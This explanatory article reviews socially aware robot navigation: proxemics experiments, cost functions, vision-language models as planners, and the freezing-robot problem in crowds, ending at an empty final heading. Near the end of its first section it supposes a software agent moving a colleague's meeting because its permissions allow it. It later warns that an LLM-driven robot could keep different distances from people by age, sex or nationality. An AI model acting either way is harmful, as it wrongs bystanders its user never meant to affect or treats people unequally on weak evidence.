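# Lessons from socially aware robot navigation for language-model agents that follow norms

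## What socially aware navigation is and where language models enter

Socially aware robot navigation, or social navigation, means moving a robot to a goal without worsening the experience of the people around it. The field grew out of research on human-robot interaction, where early researchers building robots to guide or assist people found that moving among those people was a hard problem in itself. In *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023) trace the topic back more than twenty years. Of the 156 papers they sorted by type of robot, 116 concern mobile ground robots, 22 autonomous vehicles, and 18 drones or other flying robots.

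A simple scene shows most of the difficulty. A wheeled robot has to reach the far end of an office corridor, and halfway along, two colleagues stand facing each other, talking. The shortest route runs between them, and the gap is wide enough for the robot. The robot wouldn't touch anyone by going through, but it would interrupt the conversation. A person who took that route would probably duck and apologise. The robot has room to pass behind one of the colleagues instead, which would take a few seconds longer.

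People in conversation usually hold a facing formation, or F-formation, in which each has equal and direct access to the space between them. *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021) describes the innermost part, the o-space, as an empty area that the participants surround and look into. An ordinary obstacle map marks the o-space as free floor. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) recommends that robots treat such standing groups as impassable, but a robot can follow this advice only if it can recognise a group. If the same two people stood in the same spots but back to back, looking at their phones, the best path might be between them, down the middle of the corridor.

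Robots can do useful work without socially aware navigation. RHINO and MINERVA, two museum guide robots from 1997 and 1998, served thousands of tour requests with software that treated visitors as obstacles that do not react. Mavrogiannis and colleagues write that such robots tend to block the way of people nearby, and that a robot and a pedestrian can fall into a "reciprocal dance", in which each one's dodge surprises the other.

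### A definition and eight principles

Socially aware navigation long had no agreed definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) provides one, drawn up after a 2022 symposium. It defines a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of the agents around it, including other robots, "is not degraded or is even enhanced". The standard is the robot's effect on others, so it does not have to move as a human would. A robot that avoids disturbing others by staying still does not meet the definition, because it must also achieve its own goals.

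Singamaneni and colleagues define the subject through the robot's conduct instead. A socially aware robot detects people and puts their safety first, keeps disturbance and confusion low, shows where it intends to go, and settles conflicts in a social manner even if its own task suffers. They add that most research leaves that last demand alone, because it calls for an understanding of human intentions. The two definitions mostly agree in practice, but the one from Francis and colleagues is easier to break down into things a robot might optimise. They name eight principles:

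1. Safety: the robot does not run over anyone's toes, and does not damage the building or other robots either.
2. Comfort: it does not cut people off or move in jerks, even where no collision threatens.
3. Legibility: it moves so that others can infer its goal, for instance which side of a hallway it will take.
4. Politeness: it announces "excuse me" when a narrow hallway forces it close to somebody.
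5. Social competency: it keeps to the side of the corridor that people there keep to, although neither side is better in itself.
6. Understanding other agents: it establishes whether two people are conversing before it passes between them.
7. Proactivity: it offers a person the lift first, so that the two do not block each other at the door.
8. Contextual appropriateness: a robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor puts speed ahead of politeness.

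Safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, competency, understanding and proactivity are objectives that the robot pursues alongside its main task. They overlap, since clearer motion is often safer motion. Francis and colleagues treat context as the weighting that determines how much each objective counts at a given moment, rather than as an objective itself. A mail robot and an emergency cart can share a hospital corridor and pursue the same objectives with quite different weights. A robot may drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with the same floor plan. In a small lift, nobody can keep the usual distance from others, so people expect less space.

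Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* that these principles remain hard to translate into concrete costs or metrics. Researchers can count collisions, but they often need a human judge to assess politeness. They define comfort by how people react, so no formula can determine it in advance.

### How the robot chooses a path

A typical robot runs a loop, often around ten times a second. Cameras and laser scanners supply raw data, and software picks out walls, furniture and people from it. A prediction step estimates where each person will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path, usually at two scales. A global planner finds a route through the building, and a local planner works out the next few metres. Finally, a controller converts the path into speeds and turns for the wheels or legs.

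Song, Le and colleagues (2026) object in *HumAIN* that many planners predict people's movements by reducing each person to a point or a moving circle with a position and a velocity. This leaves out gait, head direction and hip rotation, which pedestrians use to tell when someone is about to change course.

The planner needs a way to compare paths, and the usual one is a cost function, a formula that gives each possible path a penalty. Mavrogiannis and colleagues write the general form as a sum of two parts:

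total cost = c(path) + λ × s(path, predicted movements of others)

Here c covers factors that concern only the robot, such as travel time and smoothness, s covers social factors, such as personal space, and λ (lambda) is the weight on s. Hard constraints rule out any path that hits a wall or a person. The planner picks the remaining path with the lowest weighted total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct path through the corridor has a private cost of 12 and the way round has a private cost of 15. Only crossing the o-space carries a social penalty, which is 10. With λ at 0, the robot takes the direct path because 12 is less than 15. With λ at 1, the direct path totals 22, so the robot goes round. The two paths are equal at 15 when λ is 0.3. An emergency cart with λ at 0.1 would go between the two people, for a total of 13, and would be right to do so under the principle of context.

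The planner can fail in two ways whatever the weights are. If s has no term for conversations, no value of λ will make the planner take them into account. And if the planner produces only the shortest path, it has no other path to compare it with. Fang and colleagues ran into the second problem with a standard route-finding algorithm, so they used intermediate points to add detours to the candidate paths.

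Engineers can also let a robot learn its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a policy (a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does) improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions or crowding. In learning from demonstrations, the system learns from recordings of people walking or steering a robot. The policy may copy the recorded movements directly, or an algorithm may infer a reward function that would explain them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

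### Three places to get a norm from

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation, whether or not anyone has written it down. *ACME* (2026), a dataset paper, notes that designers of self-driving cars can rely on traffic law, lane markings and rights of way, whereas the rules of walking vary across cultures and settings and are rarely written down. Designers of social robots therefore need another way to find the norms, and *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive approaches.

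The earliest approach was to code norms by hand. A programmer picks a distance to keep from each person, perhaps with help from proxemics, the study of how people use space. The classic result in that field is the anthropologist Edward Hall's set of distance zones. Anyone can inspect such a rule and see why the robot obeyed it, but the numbers can be rather arbitrary. According to *RLSLM* (2025), earlier studies often set the radius of personal space by intuition and experience, and most navigation work with social rules lacks a quantitative basis in behavioural experiments.

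Norms can also be learned from demonstrations, which capture habits that nobody thought to write down, but also the local habits of wherever they were recorded. In *SoGuDiff*, Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) also object that many learned policies settle on a single way of behaving that cannot be adjusted afterwards, which in the corridor example would mean that training has fixed λ and hidden it. Their planner lets an operator set the passing distance, the yielding side and the deference to groups at deployment.

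The newest source is a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), a large model that takes images and text and answers in text. Its training data contain much about queues, conversations and people posing for photographs, so it may recognise situations that programmers did not list and that are missing from robot recordings. Song and colleagues note that such models need heavy computation and are sensitive to prompt wording and unfamiliar surroundings. Liao and colleagues add that when VLMs are asked for trajectories, the numbers they produce can be unstable from one step to the next.

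Newer navigation systems are not always better. Liao and colleagues ran several systems along a crowded 150-metre campus corridor, six times each. A hand-coded method that models people as repelling forces spent the least time within 0.3 metres of any obstacle, an average of 4.4 seconds per run, but the human supervisor had to stop it 16 times in all, 13 of them because it was heading into an off-limits car park. CityWalker, which learned from many videos of people walking, spent 16.6 seconds within that distance and had to be stopped 24 times. G2-Nav, the team's own system, spent 6.9 seconds and never had to be stopped.

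G2-Nav's result depends on both a VLM and a cost map that engineers designed by hand. The VLM scores each relevant person or object from 1 (worth watching) to 5 (immediate danger), or minus 1 for a pedestrian worth following. The cost map combines these scores with terms for the goal, obstacles and ground the robot should stay off. The trial was small, the team was testing its own design, and the recorded times excluded the supervisor's pauses, which makes the systems that needed them look faster. The trial also measured distances, times and stops, which are only proxies for what the people in the corridor thought.

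### Where language models enter

VLMs belong to the wider class of foundation models: large models, pretrained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. A planner in which such a model proposes, scores or selects actions is a foundation-model planner. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, sort the ways of connecting a VLM to a robot into five:

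1. As a reasoner and selector, the VLM chooses among goals or paths that other software has already found to be feasible, as in the path-selection system that Fang and colleagues built.
2. As an evaluator, it judges possible behaviour, and the planner adds that judgement to its cost function as one more term.
3. As the basis of a semantic map, it links places to words, so that the robot can look up a described object or area and find where it is.
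4. As a source of intermediate representations, it supplies waypoints, attention maps, short programs or numerical codes that a local planner or a smaller policy then uses.
5. As an action interface, it produces commands or coded actions itself, from images and instructions.

Models built for direct action are usually called vision-language-action models. Google DeepMind's current one is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) introduced in November. Cai and colleagues observe that early models of this kind were mainly for handling objects, and that social navigation was a possible later use.

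Speed explains much of the variety. According to the survey, a VLM takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to answer, while local control needs an update about every tenth of a second. In the campus trial, the VLM took four seconds on average and the robot's top speed was one metre per second, so the robot could travel four metres, passing between people in conversation, before the VLM gave a new answer. Cai and colleagues therefore favour hybrids, in which the VLM interprets the scene and a fast conventional controller prevents collisions.

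Their formal scheme also accounts for context. The VLM's output can change the cost function's weights, λ, while the robot drives, in response to situations no programmer foresaw, such as a hospital emergency or a cramped lift. Whether a given model sets those weights well has to be tested.

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, in software or through a robot, as well as answering questions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented Google's system for robotic agents in July, and its functions include coordinating tools and getting several robots to work together. Other agents work only in software, where nothing moves, and might manage a calendar or send email. A software agent can also wrong somebody without breaking any explicit constraint, for example by moving a colleague's meeting because the permissions allow it. The colleague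 is a bystander, a person who is affected by the agent but is not its user, much like the two people in the corridor. The parallel is limited because a robot can measure its distance from a person in metres, while a software agent managing a calendar has no such convenient measure.

Robotics findings therefore need testing on these newer systems before anyone relies on them there, however natural the analogy looks. For each finding, the relevant questions are what researchers found with robots, whether anyone has tried it on a system built on a foundation model, and what happened. The kind of trial also matters. Liao and colleagues also compared planned paths with those of human operators in 83 recorded drives. CityWalker came close to G2-Nav in that comparison, with an average deviation of 0.60 metres against 0.55, and those figures would not have led anyone to expect the live corridor result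 of 24 stops against none. Removing G2-Nav's emergency check even improved its match with the recordings, to 0.48 metres, because the human operators had seen everyone coming and had not needed to brake. Agreement with a recording is thus weaker evidence than a live run among people who react.

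## Keeping a comfortable distance from people

A planner that penalises closeness needs a figure for how close is too close. Roboticists often take their first guess from the American anthropologist Edward Hall, who coined the word proxemics in 1963 and described four zones around a person in *The Hidden Dimension* three years later. Each zone has a close and a far phase. Samarakoon, Muthugala and Jayasekara (2022), in *A Review on Human–Robot Proxemics*, give the measurements as follows:

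| Zone | Close phase | Far phase | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | under 15 cm | 15–46 cm | embracing, touching, whispering |
| Personal | 46–76 cm | 76–122 cm | good friends and family |
| Social | 1.2–2.1 m | 2.1–3.7 m | acquaintances |
| Public | 3.7–7.6 m | over 7.6 m | public speaking |

The values look exact because they were converted from feet and inches (122 centimetres is four feet), but Hall estimated the distances by eye, using cues such as the reach of an arm. He observed and interviewed healthy middle-class adults, mainly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business or the professions. He warned against treating them as typical even of Americans. He was also describing the distances people keep from each other, and researchers had to run experiments to find out whether people want the same distance from a wheeled robot.

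### Approach experiments

In the standard experiment, a robot drives towards a person standing on a mark, and the person says "stop" when it has come close enough. Sometimes the person walks up to the robot instead.

Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, did both with 30 people, some of whom had experience with robots. Their robot, the PR2, has a wheeled base, two arms and a movable head. The head pointed at the participant's face in some trials and at the legs in others, and either the robot's own software or a remote operator drove it. Mead and Matarić, in *Robots Have Needs Too*, put the average distances between people and the robot in this experiment at 0.25 to 0.52 metres, mostly inside Hall's intimate zone. Experience with robots or pets shortened the distance. When the robot's head turned to their faces, women wanted more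 room and men wanted less. Samarakoon and colleagues list both differences as 5 centimetres.

Michael Walters and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire pooled their own trials in 2009, most of them with PeopleBot, a wheeled robot that they fitted with more or less human-looking parts. The average comfortable distance was 57 centimetres, measured from the robot's trunk to the person's. They proposed starting from 57 and adding or subtracting corrections: plus 3 if the robot looks humanoid, minus 7 if it is handing something over, plus 4 if it is only passing, plus 2 from the front and minus 2 from the side. A humanoid robot bringing a cup would stop at 57 + 3 − 7 = 53 centimetres, leaving direction aside. The largest correction, plus 13, was for a first meeting with a robot that seemed inconsistent, for instance because its voice did not suit its body. Adding the corrections up assumes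 that they act independently, and the team already had signs that some do not. They also found large differences between individuals, which no correction for the robot's looks or task can capture.

The Hertfordshire average of 57 centimetres is weak evidence that people treat robots much as they treat each other. In older research, people stopped about 51 centimetres from another person, but they also stopped 55 centimetres from a headless tailor's dummy. An average can also hide two quite different groups. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes an early PeopleBot experiment in which 60% of participants were comfortable at distances they might keep from a person. The other 40% or so let the robot come closer than 45 centimetres, perhaps because they did not regard it as a social being.

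In a laboratory experiment, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) varied both the manner and the gaze of a humanoid robot called Wakamaru. The robot behaved likeably towards some participants and unpleasantly towards others, and it either met their eyes or looked away. People who disliked the robot stood further back when it looked at them more, while people who liked it stood in about the same place either way. Those who disliked it also told it less about themselves. If this is right, engineers can't apply a fixed correction for gaze, because its effect depends on what the person already thinks of the robot.

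### How well the findings agree

The experiments do not agree well. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), people stopped 48 centimetres from a small robot on average, and the distance did not differ significantly whether the robot looked at them or glanced around at random. Pet owners came closer to the PR2 than other people did, but according to Samarakoon and colleagues, they kept further from Wakamaru.

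The evidence is more consistent that people let a robot come closer as they get used to it. *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* (Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered study in which a mobile manufacturing robot approached 72 people in a corridor. The comfortable distance shrank as participants gained experience. It is less clear how long this effect lasts. In a six-week study with PeopleBot, the average distance started at 0.50 metres, fell to 0.43 in the second week and was back at 0.51 in the sixth, according to the 2022 review.

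In the Hertfordshire trials, the distances for approaches from the front and the side differed by only 3 centimetres. Direction mattered more when researchers in Eindhoven had robots drive past people instead of up to them. They tested 20 people with the humanoid robot Pepper and 21 others with a box-shaped warehouse vehicle. On a seven-point comfort scale, Pepper averaged 5.5 when it passed in front of people and 4.2 when it passed behind them. The vehicle averaged 5.4 in front and 4.9 behind. Scores for passing on the left and right were about the same. Some participants said they could hear the robot behind them, and even feel the floor vibrate, but couldn't see where it was going. However, participants only had to stand still and attend to the robot. A person absorbed in a phone might not notice a robot behind them and might be startled by one in front.

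The evidence on how culture affects comfortable distance is thin. In one experiment that Samarakoon and colleagues list, German participants placed a small Nao robot 0.86 metres from a person for a conversation, and Arab participants placed it 0.66 metres away. Yet in a 2017 comparison of how close people let strangers come, Saudi Arabia had one of the widest distances, above 1.2 metres. "Arab" is a broad label, and people may not treat a small robot as they would a stranger.

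Pooling the studies might settle some of this, and Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tried this in their review and meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* They had to get some of the values by email and estimate others from the figures and text of the original articles. A pooled average is therefore affected by errors in recovering these values, as well as by differences in what the experimenters measured.

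Those differences are large, with average distances ranging from 0.25 to 1.8 metres in the studies Mead and Matarić cite. Some of the spread comes from what people are asked. People let the PR2 come within half a metre when asked where they would be comfortable, but chose 0.94 metres on average when asked about a conversation with the same robot. How well the robot understands people also matters. In another experiment, 100 people gave a robot 50 instructions by speech and pointing from ten distances. The robot was set to understand 40% of them, either evenly at all distances or mostly around one distance. Participants shifted their preferred distance towards where they thought the robot understood them best, so preferred distances may partly reflect how well the robot's microphone works as well as people's sense of personal space.

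Work outside the laboratory has not made the findings on distance more consistent. In *Come Closer* (2023), visitors who spoke to a robot receptionist stood between 0.41 and 1.47 metres away, mostly nearer than the social zone that Hall's scheme would suggest for a stranger at a desk. *SensHRPS* (2025), a study of people facing a tall and very human-looking robot, still describes the findings as inconsistent. Published distances are therefore unlikely to be reliable to the centimetre, but an engineer can probably assume that people become less comfortable as a robot gets closer than about a metre, and that they differ a lot in how close is too close.

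### From a distance to a cost

The simplest way to make a planner keep a robot away from people is to draw a circle around each person and reject every path that enters it. An engineer might set the radius at 46 centimetres, the limit of Hall's intimate zone. The planner then rejects a path that passes 45 centimetres from someone but applies no penalty at 47, although nobody's comfort changes so abruptly. In a narrow corridor, the circle may leave the robot no path at all.

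A Gaussian cost replaces the hard edge with a slope. If d is the distance to the person, the penalty is

s(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ (sigma) sets how far the penalty reaches. It equals 1 at the person's position, falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ and to 0.14 at twice that. The Eindhoven researchers found that the same curve turned upside down fitted their comfort ratings well, along with ratings from two earlier studies that used other robots or set-ups. So the shape has some experimental support, although the level of comfort varied with the situation. People who were walking when they met the robot gave higher ratings than people who had to stand still.

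The social force model works without comparing whole paths. The physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published it in 1995 to simulate pedestrians, and roboticists took it over. At every moment the robot's acceleration is a sum of a pull towards the goal and a push away from each person:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + sum of A × exp(−d/B) × n

τ (tau) is the time the robot takes to get back to its desired velocity, A is the strength of the push, B is how quickly it fades with distance, and n is the direction from the person to the robot. With B at 0.3 metres, the push is about ten times as strong at 0.5 metres as at 1.2 metres. Helbing and Molnár stretched the field into an ellipse along each pedestrian's direction of walking, which gives people more room in front. The hand-coded method in the campus trial by Liao and colleagues is of this type, and it kept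 heading for the car park because empty tarmac exerts no push.

A small example shows how much depends on the settings. A person stands beside a corridor. The straight path is 6 metres long and passes 0.5 metres from the person, while a detour that passes 1.2 metres away is 6.2 metres long. Suppose the private cost is the length of the path, σ is 0.5 metres, and the social cost is counted once, at the closest point to the person (many planners add it up along the whole path). The social cost is then 0.61 for the straight path and 0.06 for the detour.

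With a weight λ of 0.2, the straight path totals 6.12 and the detour 6.21, so the robot brushes past. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 6.30 and 6.23, so it goes round. The switch comes at about 0.36. Changing σ can also reverse the choice. If an engineer trusted the short PR2 distances and set σ to 0.3, keeping λ at 0.5, the straight path would total 6.12 and the detour 6.20, so the robot would brush past again. The experiments do not establish which σ is right, so the choice between these two paths depends on someone's judgement.

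Even "0.5 metres" needs a definition, because distance can be measured between bodies, as in the example, or between their centres, as the Eindhoven researchers did. With a robot 48 centimetres wide and shoulders averaging 42 centimetres, half a metre between centres leaves a gap of about 5 centimetres when the robot passes at someone's side. A planner that copied the number without the definition could be wrong by more than all the Hertfordshire corrections combined.

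### One radius for every activity

Measurements suggest that a comfortable distance depends on a person's posture and on what the robot is doing, which a fixed zone of any shape doesn't account for. In an experiment that Samarakoon and colleagues list, people wanted an approaching robot to stop 95 centimetres away when they were standing and 96 when they were walking, but only 78 when they were sitting and 82 when they were lying down. In the Hertfordshire trials, people accepted 49 centimetres when the robot handed them something and 60 when they talked to it, so a robot that always stayed 60 centimetres away would be too far to hand things over well.

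The usual solution is to let the zone change. Some planners stretch the Gaussian ahead of a person who is walking, and the Hertfordshire sum also gives an adjustable zone. Mitsunaga and colleagues (2008) went further by having a robot start with Hall's distances and adjust them to each person through reinforcement learning. This handles individual differences better than any table can, but it causes some uncomfortable moments while the robot learns. It suits a companion robot at home more than a delivery robot that meets each passer-by once.

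*Spatial and Other Social Engagement Cues in a Child Robot Interaction* notes that children kept further from PeopleBot than adults did, so a robot might plausibly adjust its distance for age. The 2022 review lists distances of 1.75 metres for children and half a metre or less for adults. The comparison is imperfect because the children met the robot in groups and the adults met it alone. Younger children stand closer to each other than older children do, so a rule taken from human proxemics would wrongly bring the robot closer to them.

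The evidence on emotion is weaker still. Leichtmann and colleagues varied the size of the room and had the robot approach each participant both during a mental task and without one. Neither change directly affected the comfortable distance. Small rooms and mental load made people feel more aroused and less in control, and those feelings were associated with larger distances, so the team advises robots to keep further from workers in stressful surroundings. That seems sensible, but it rests on an indirect effect. Experiments on emotions displayed by the robot give contradictory results. In one experiment in the 2022 review, people stood closer to a sad robot face than to a happy one (0.45 metres against 0.60). In another, they stood further from a sad Pepper robot than from a happy one (1.37 metres against 1.09).

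When a robot can't tell which case applies, the Hertfordshire team advised assuming the larger distance, since people would interpret it as respect. This is a reasonable default, but it has limits. People in an early corridor trial disliked a robot that entered their intimate zone but thought it didn't need to stay very far away, and a robot that always keeps that far away will often be unable to get past.

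### Whether a vision-language model can judge the distance

An adjustable zone needs something that recognises the activity, and a VLM might help with this. It would also need to judge how far away a person is, or get that from another part of the system, and choose a distance that suits the situation.

*Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well humans and models estimate measurements from photographs of indoor scenes. Each question gives the real size or position of a few objects and asks for a measurement of another. The typical error (root mean square, which weights large misses heavily) was 0.27 metres for humans, 0.78 for GPT-5-mini and 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models' errors are larger than the 0.7-metre difference between passing somebody at 0.5 metres and going round at 1.2. However, the figures mix sizes with distances, and the questions were about furniture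 and other objects, not people. On depth alone, which is closest to what a robot needs, the two models scored 59 and 62 out of 100 for relative accuracy, against 76 for humans. Both are light models from 2025, so newer and larger ones may well do better.

Full-size models have made large errors too. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025) shows GPT-5 estimating a difference in depth as 0.8 metres when it was 2 metres, though this is a single example chosen to illustrate a weakness. People were also less accurate when asked for exact distances in *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025). Some of a model's apparent error can come from the test itself. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) enlarged the red arrow that marks the point in question, so that the test would measure depth estimation and not whether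 a model could find the arrow.

A robot has little reason to rely on a VLM to measure its distance from people. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) gave a small VLM access to an object detector, a depth estimator and ordinary geometric formulas, and its accuracy on absolute distances rose from 0.46 to 0.74 out of 1. Most of the remaining error came from the detector. Many mobile robots also carry a laser scanner, which measures the gap to a person's legs directly.

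Choosing the right distance is the harder half, and it has been tested less. The closest test is in Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, which labelled 1,243 pictures from a robot's camera with one of four danger levels based on Hall's zones and had three small open models sort them. All three did about as well as random guessing. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL found 40% of the high-danger scenes and the other two found under 3%. With a longer prompt and some training, Qwen's figure rose to 79%, but with many false alarms. The models also marked the person's location, and they did this no more accurately when they got the danger level right than when they got it wrong.

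These models have between two and four billion parameters, and the researchers set the labels by eye, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models. The labels also equate closeness with danger, so a model might lose marks for correctly saying that a visitor who has walked up to a robot to ask for directions is in no danger. A better test would be to stop a robot where the model chose and ask the person there whether the distance is comfortable, as experimenters have done with hand-set distances for twenty years.

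Such a test should also check whether the model keeps different distances from different kinds of people. A VLM that can see that someone is sitting down can also guess their age, sex and nationality. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) includes two tasks in which a language model must give the distance a particular person would want the robot to keep, and the distance the robot should keep. These tasks build on the premise, from earlier robotics work, that people from different cultures prefer different distances. Because the cultural averages agree so poorly, a robot that acted on such a guess would be treating strangers unequally on very little evidence.

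## The robot that stops in a crowd

Once the surroundings become complex enough, a planner that keeps clear of everybody classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or dodges needlessly. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. The people around the robot keep walking, so a way through usually exists.

Growing uncertainty is the more obvious cause. A planner that predicts each person separately, for instance by assuming constant velocity, has to allow for more error the further ahead it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person half a metre wide is walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide, leaving 0.95 metres free on each side. The robot needs 0.7 metres to pass, and its planner allows for 0.15 metres of sideways drift per second. If the two will meet in three seconds, the allowance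 is 0.45 metres, which leaves 0.5 metres on each side, so the planner rejects both. With one second to go, it leaves 0.8 metres, which is enough to pass. But the robot has already braked, and in a crowd another person is by then three seconds away, so the planner rejects both sides again.

Some teams therefore built better models of individual walkers, and others held the predicted uncertainty at a low value and replanned often. Trautman and Krause argued that neither approach would be enough, because the quality of the individual predictions has little effect on whether the robot freezes.

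The same corridor shows why. Two people now walk down it side by side, and the planner has a perfect forecast of both. There is 0.45 metres between each person and the nearer wall, and 0.5 metres between the two. The robot needs a gap of 0.7 metres, so it stops even with that forecast. Yet the gaps add up to 1.4 metres. If both people drift 25 centimetres towards one wall, the gap at the other wall grows to 0.7 metres and the robot can pass. People often make room for each other like this. The forecast left it out because it described where the two would walk if nobody needed the room, but where they actually walk depends on what the robot does. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, also conclude that a robot that does not expect cooperation will choose a highly evasive manoeuvre even if it knows everyone's exact trajectory.

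A robot can also freeze without a dense crowd around it. Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out that if a planner ignores how the robot and a person affect each other, a single person who is close enough can make the robot stop or swerve for no good reason. Robots guided by VLMs have also gotten stuck, so the problem isn't limited to older planners.

### Predicting the robot and the people together

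Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict everyone's path at once, with the robot as one more member of the crowd. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a Gaussian process for each party, which is a probability distribution over whole paths. It then multiplies these distributions together with a term for cooperation:

probability of a set of paths ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

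ψ = product, over every pair and every moment, of 1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two bodies in a pair at that moment, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the term counts. With α at 1 and h at 0.5, a factor is 0.63 when the two are 0.5 metres apart and 0.95 when they are 1.5 metres apart. Because the factors multiply over many moments, any set of paths that keeps two bodies close together becomes very improbable. The robot finds the most probable set, takes the first step of its own path from that set, and recalculates.

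In the corridor, the set of paths in which all three stay on course gets almost no weight. A set in which the two people move aside would be slightly less likely if they were walking alone, but it avoids the penalty and so gets the most weight. The robot then follows its own path from that set, so the prediction also serves as its plan.

The number of combinations is a serious obstacle. Mavrogiannis and colleagues give the example of seven agents who can each move in eight directions at each of 20 time steps, which makes 8 to the power of 140 joint outcomes. Sampling a million joint outcomes from distributions that describe what each agent intends consistently produced unsafe and inefficient solutions. Planners of this kind have to approximate, and their designers can't guarantee that the chosen path is the best.

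### The cafeteria trial

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A small wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Between five and thirty people were there during a typical lunch hour. Their behaviour was unscripted, although signs on the doors warned of a robot and of filming. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd and supplied data on the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Diners could barely see the robot in its original form, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

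The team completed 488 runs in about three months. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The team counted these runs as unsafe. The planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The joint planner, interacting Gaussian processes, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. An extended version that allowed for several places a diner might be heading was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. The separate planner also had this better model of where individuals were going, but it still did worse than the simpler joint planner, which lacked it. This is good evidence for Trautman and Krause's claim that cooperation matters more than individual prediction.

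The headline difference of more than threefold is probably too large. The team's counts by crowd density show that the separate planner happened to face denser crowds. If the extended joint planner had faced the same mix of crowds and kept its own failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, half the separate planner's rate. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all of these planners failed consistently.

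The cafeteria trial also included a reactive planner that drove straight for the goal and only adjusted its speed. It was never unsafe, but it stopped moving forward once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Judged on safety alone, it would have been the best autonomous planner in the trial. At most crowd densities, the extended joint planner took about as long as a human driving the robot by remote control.

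### When people do not do their half

Another method, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), uses a fixed rule to divide the work of avoiding a collision. Jur van den Berg and colleagues presented it in 2009 for groups of agents that all run the same program. For each pair, the method works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within the next few seconds, then finds the smallest change, u, that would take the pair's relative velocity out of that set. Each agent changes its velocity by at least u/2. So every neighbour rules out some of the robot's possible velocities, and the robot takes the remaining one closest to its preferred velocity.

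Suppose u is a sideways change of 0.4 metres per second, and the other party is a person looking at a phone. The robot contributes 0.2 and the person nothing. At the next calculation 0.2 is still needed, and the robot contributes half of that, then half of what is left. After four rounds it has made 0.375 of the 0.4. At ten rounds a second, this delay would hardly matter if u stayed the same, but u grows as the two get closer, and errors in tracking the person can exceed such small corrections.

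Before their trial, Trautman and colleagues tested reciprocal velocity obstacles, the forerunner of ORCA. With noisy tracks, the method behaved erratically and failed to respond to a single person walking straight at the robot. Making it less aggressive did not help enough, so they left it out of the trial. They blamed both the noise and the assumption that everyone picks velocities by the same preset rule, so their experience does not show how much of the failure the half-share rule caused by itself.

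*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) offers a later remedy that does not rely on people at all. The robot identifies the pedestrians likely to close in on it, predicts where they will be shortly, and draws a boundary around those positions to mark the zone where it might freeze. It then turns by the smallest angle that keeps it out of that zone, and passes behind the nearest person where it can. In crowds denser than one person per square metre, the system switches to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

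The team reports a fall of more than 80% in freezing, based on simulations with one pedestrian. The pedestrian walked towards the robot at one metre per second and stopped in front of it. The team counted a freeze if the robot got stuck or oscillated for more than ten seconds. When the pedestrian started three metres away, all three older methods froze every time, and from four metres they froze in 81 to 100% of trials. Frozone never froze in either case. When the pedestrian crossed the robot's path instead, the older methods froze in at most 23% of trials, so there was less to improve.

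Results in simulated crowds were more modest. With 15 pedestrians in a corridor, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the best older method. Among five people moving at random, one older method did slightly better, succeeding in 70% of attempts to Frozone's 60%. The team also tried Frozone on two real robots but did not report freezing rates. They noted that real people made the robots' task easier by getting out of the way, and they accept that no robot can avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation.

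### Who makes room

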